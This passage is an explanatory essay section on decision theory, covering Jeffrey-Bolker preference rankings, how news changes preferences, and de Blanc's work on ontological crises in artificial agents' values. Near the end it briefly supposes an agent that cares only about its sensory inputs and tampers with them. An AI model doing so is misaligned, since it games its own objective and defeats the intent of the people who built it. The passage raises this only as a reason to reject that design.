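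Demski hopes to deal with such cases using logical induction, which assigns probabilities to claims that an agent can't yet prove or refute and improves them with more computation. He admits that if such an agent gained something from each delay, it could put off pressing the button forever while still expecting to press it.

### Ranking propositions without histories

Demski's alternative is Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematical foundations in the 1960s. Earlier, we treated a proposition as a set of histories. Bolker's version instead starts with propositions and the ways of combining them with "and", "or" and "not". Its standard axioms rule out complete histories, because they require that any proposition except a contradiction can be made more specific.

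The agent ranks these propositions directly. The main condition is that if she prefers p to q, and they can't both be true, then "p or q" must fall between them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. She should rank visiting one or the other below visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology for sure and above visiting the Getty for sure.

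This theory suits a finite mind better, but it makes belief and desire harder to separate. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.5 in sunshine for her picnic, and values sunshine at 1 and rain at −1. Another has a credence of 0.75 in sunshine, and values sunshine at 1 and rain at −3. For both of them, the average is zero, and both prefer sunshine to no news and no news to rain. Bolker proved that this is possible for a whole ranking, not just for three propositions. If the tautology has a desirability of zero, we can replace P and Des with

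P*(p) = P(p) × (1 + c × Des(p)),

Des*(p) = Des(p) × (1 + c) / (1 + c × Des(p)),

for any c that keeps 1 + c × Des(p) safely above zero, without changing the order of any two propositions. In the picnic example, c is 0.5. Unless her values are unbounded, then, we can't work out a unique set of credences from how she ranks propositions.

Joyce considers this tolerable because he thinks beliefs have to meet standards of their own. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely. Joyce would therefore add separate conditions on how confident a person is in different propositions. We need conditions like these to say that news has changed Ines's credences but not her values.

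The argument that a ranking survives news about means relied on histories leaving nothing open. If every proposition leaves something open, we can't point to a most detailed level of propositions whose ranking news can't change. But we can restate the argument. Suppose Ines compares p with q and then learns E. We assume that if the news affects only her credences, her new preference between p and q is the one she already had between "p and E" and "q and E". This assumption replaces Invariance, which we used for histories.

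So if she ranks "p and E" above "q and E" for every E she might learn, no news can reverse her preference for p over q. Suppose that, whatever the other details are, being wealthy and safe with nobody harmed is worth between 7 and 11 to her, and staying as she is with a secure job is worth between −2 and 3. Then nothing she could learn would make her prefer to stay as she is, even though neither description is close to a complete history.

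The argument assumes that a person already had a preference between "p and E" and "q and E", which may not be true of a real person. Ines had probably never compared being rich and estranged from her sister with being poor and estranged from her. When news makes her compare them, she may be applying values she already had or making up her mind for the first time.

### Finding out that the world is different

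In all these cases, the agent could describe what she might learn. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens when she can't. An agent's ontology is its picture of what kinds of things there are. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If we replace its physics with quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. Its goal no longer has a clear meaning, and it can't make plans until it finds a new one.

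When the patient learned that one pill works and another doesn't, she moved her credence between histories to which she had already assigned values. But the new possibilities were not among those histories, so the formula for expected utility now contains a u(w) with no assigned value.

de Blanc suggests translating the old values. He imagines an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. It seems obvious that it should still go to the right end, though one could just about argue for the fourth place.

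To get this answer systematically, de Blanc looks for a way of matching each new place to one or more of the old ones, with probabilities, and another way of matching them in the opposite direction. A good match lets the agent use either model to simulate the other. It should be able to translate its position into the old model, work out there what a step to the right would do, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree on what it will see. A program started from random guesses and improved them step by step. This was the best result in ten attempts:

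| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still wants to be at the right end. But suppose it had wanted to be in the second place from the left. The same matching would then give the second place in the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent hadn't known the middle place existed, and it values that place now because of how the program matched the two corridors. Its old preference was compatible with giving the middle place no value.

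de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and would take too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, since those stay the same whatever it believes about the world. He rejects this because the people who build such an agent want it to change the world, and it might instead find a way to tamper with its inputs.

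Preferences about familiar things often need no translation. People liked warm rooms before they knew about atoms, and they had no reason to stop when they learned quantum theory, because they had never defined warmth in terms of atoms. Demski's approach allows for this by letting an agent have beliefs and preferences about both tables and quarks. The reviewer of his post agrees that the problem is real, but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution until someone explains what language the propositions are in and how observations change their value.

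Some preferences are harder to preserve. Suppose Elena wants the bells of two distant churches to ring at exactly the same moment, and then learns about relativity. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether the bells rang together, and none of them is wrong. Elena has been ranking histories by something that no real history contains. She could decide to care whether the bells ring together for someone standing on the ground, which is probably close enough to what she had in mind, or she could decide that the whole idea was a mistake and stop caring about the bells. She can't use her old ranking to choose between these options, because it only covers histories with a single time for the whole universe.
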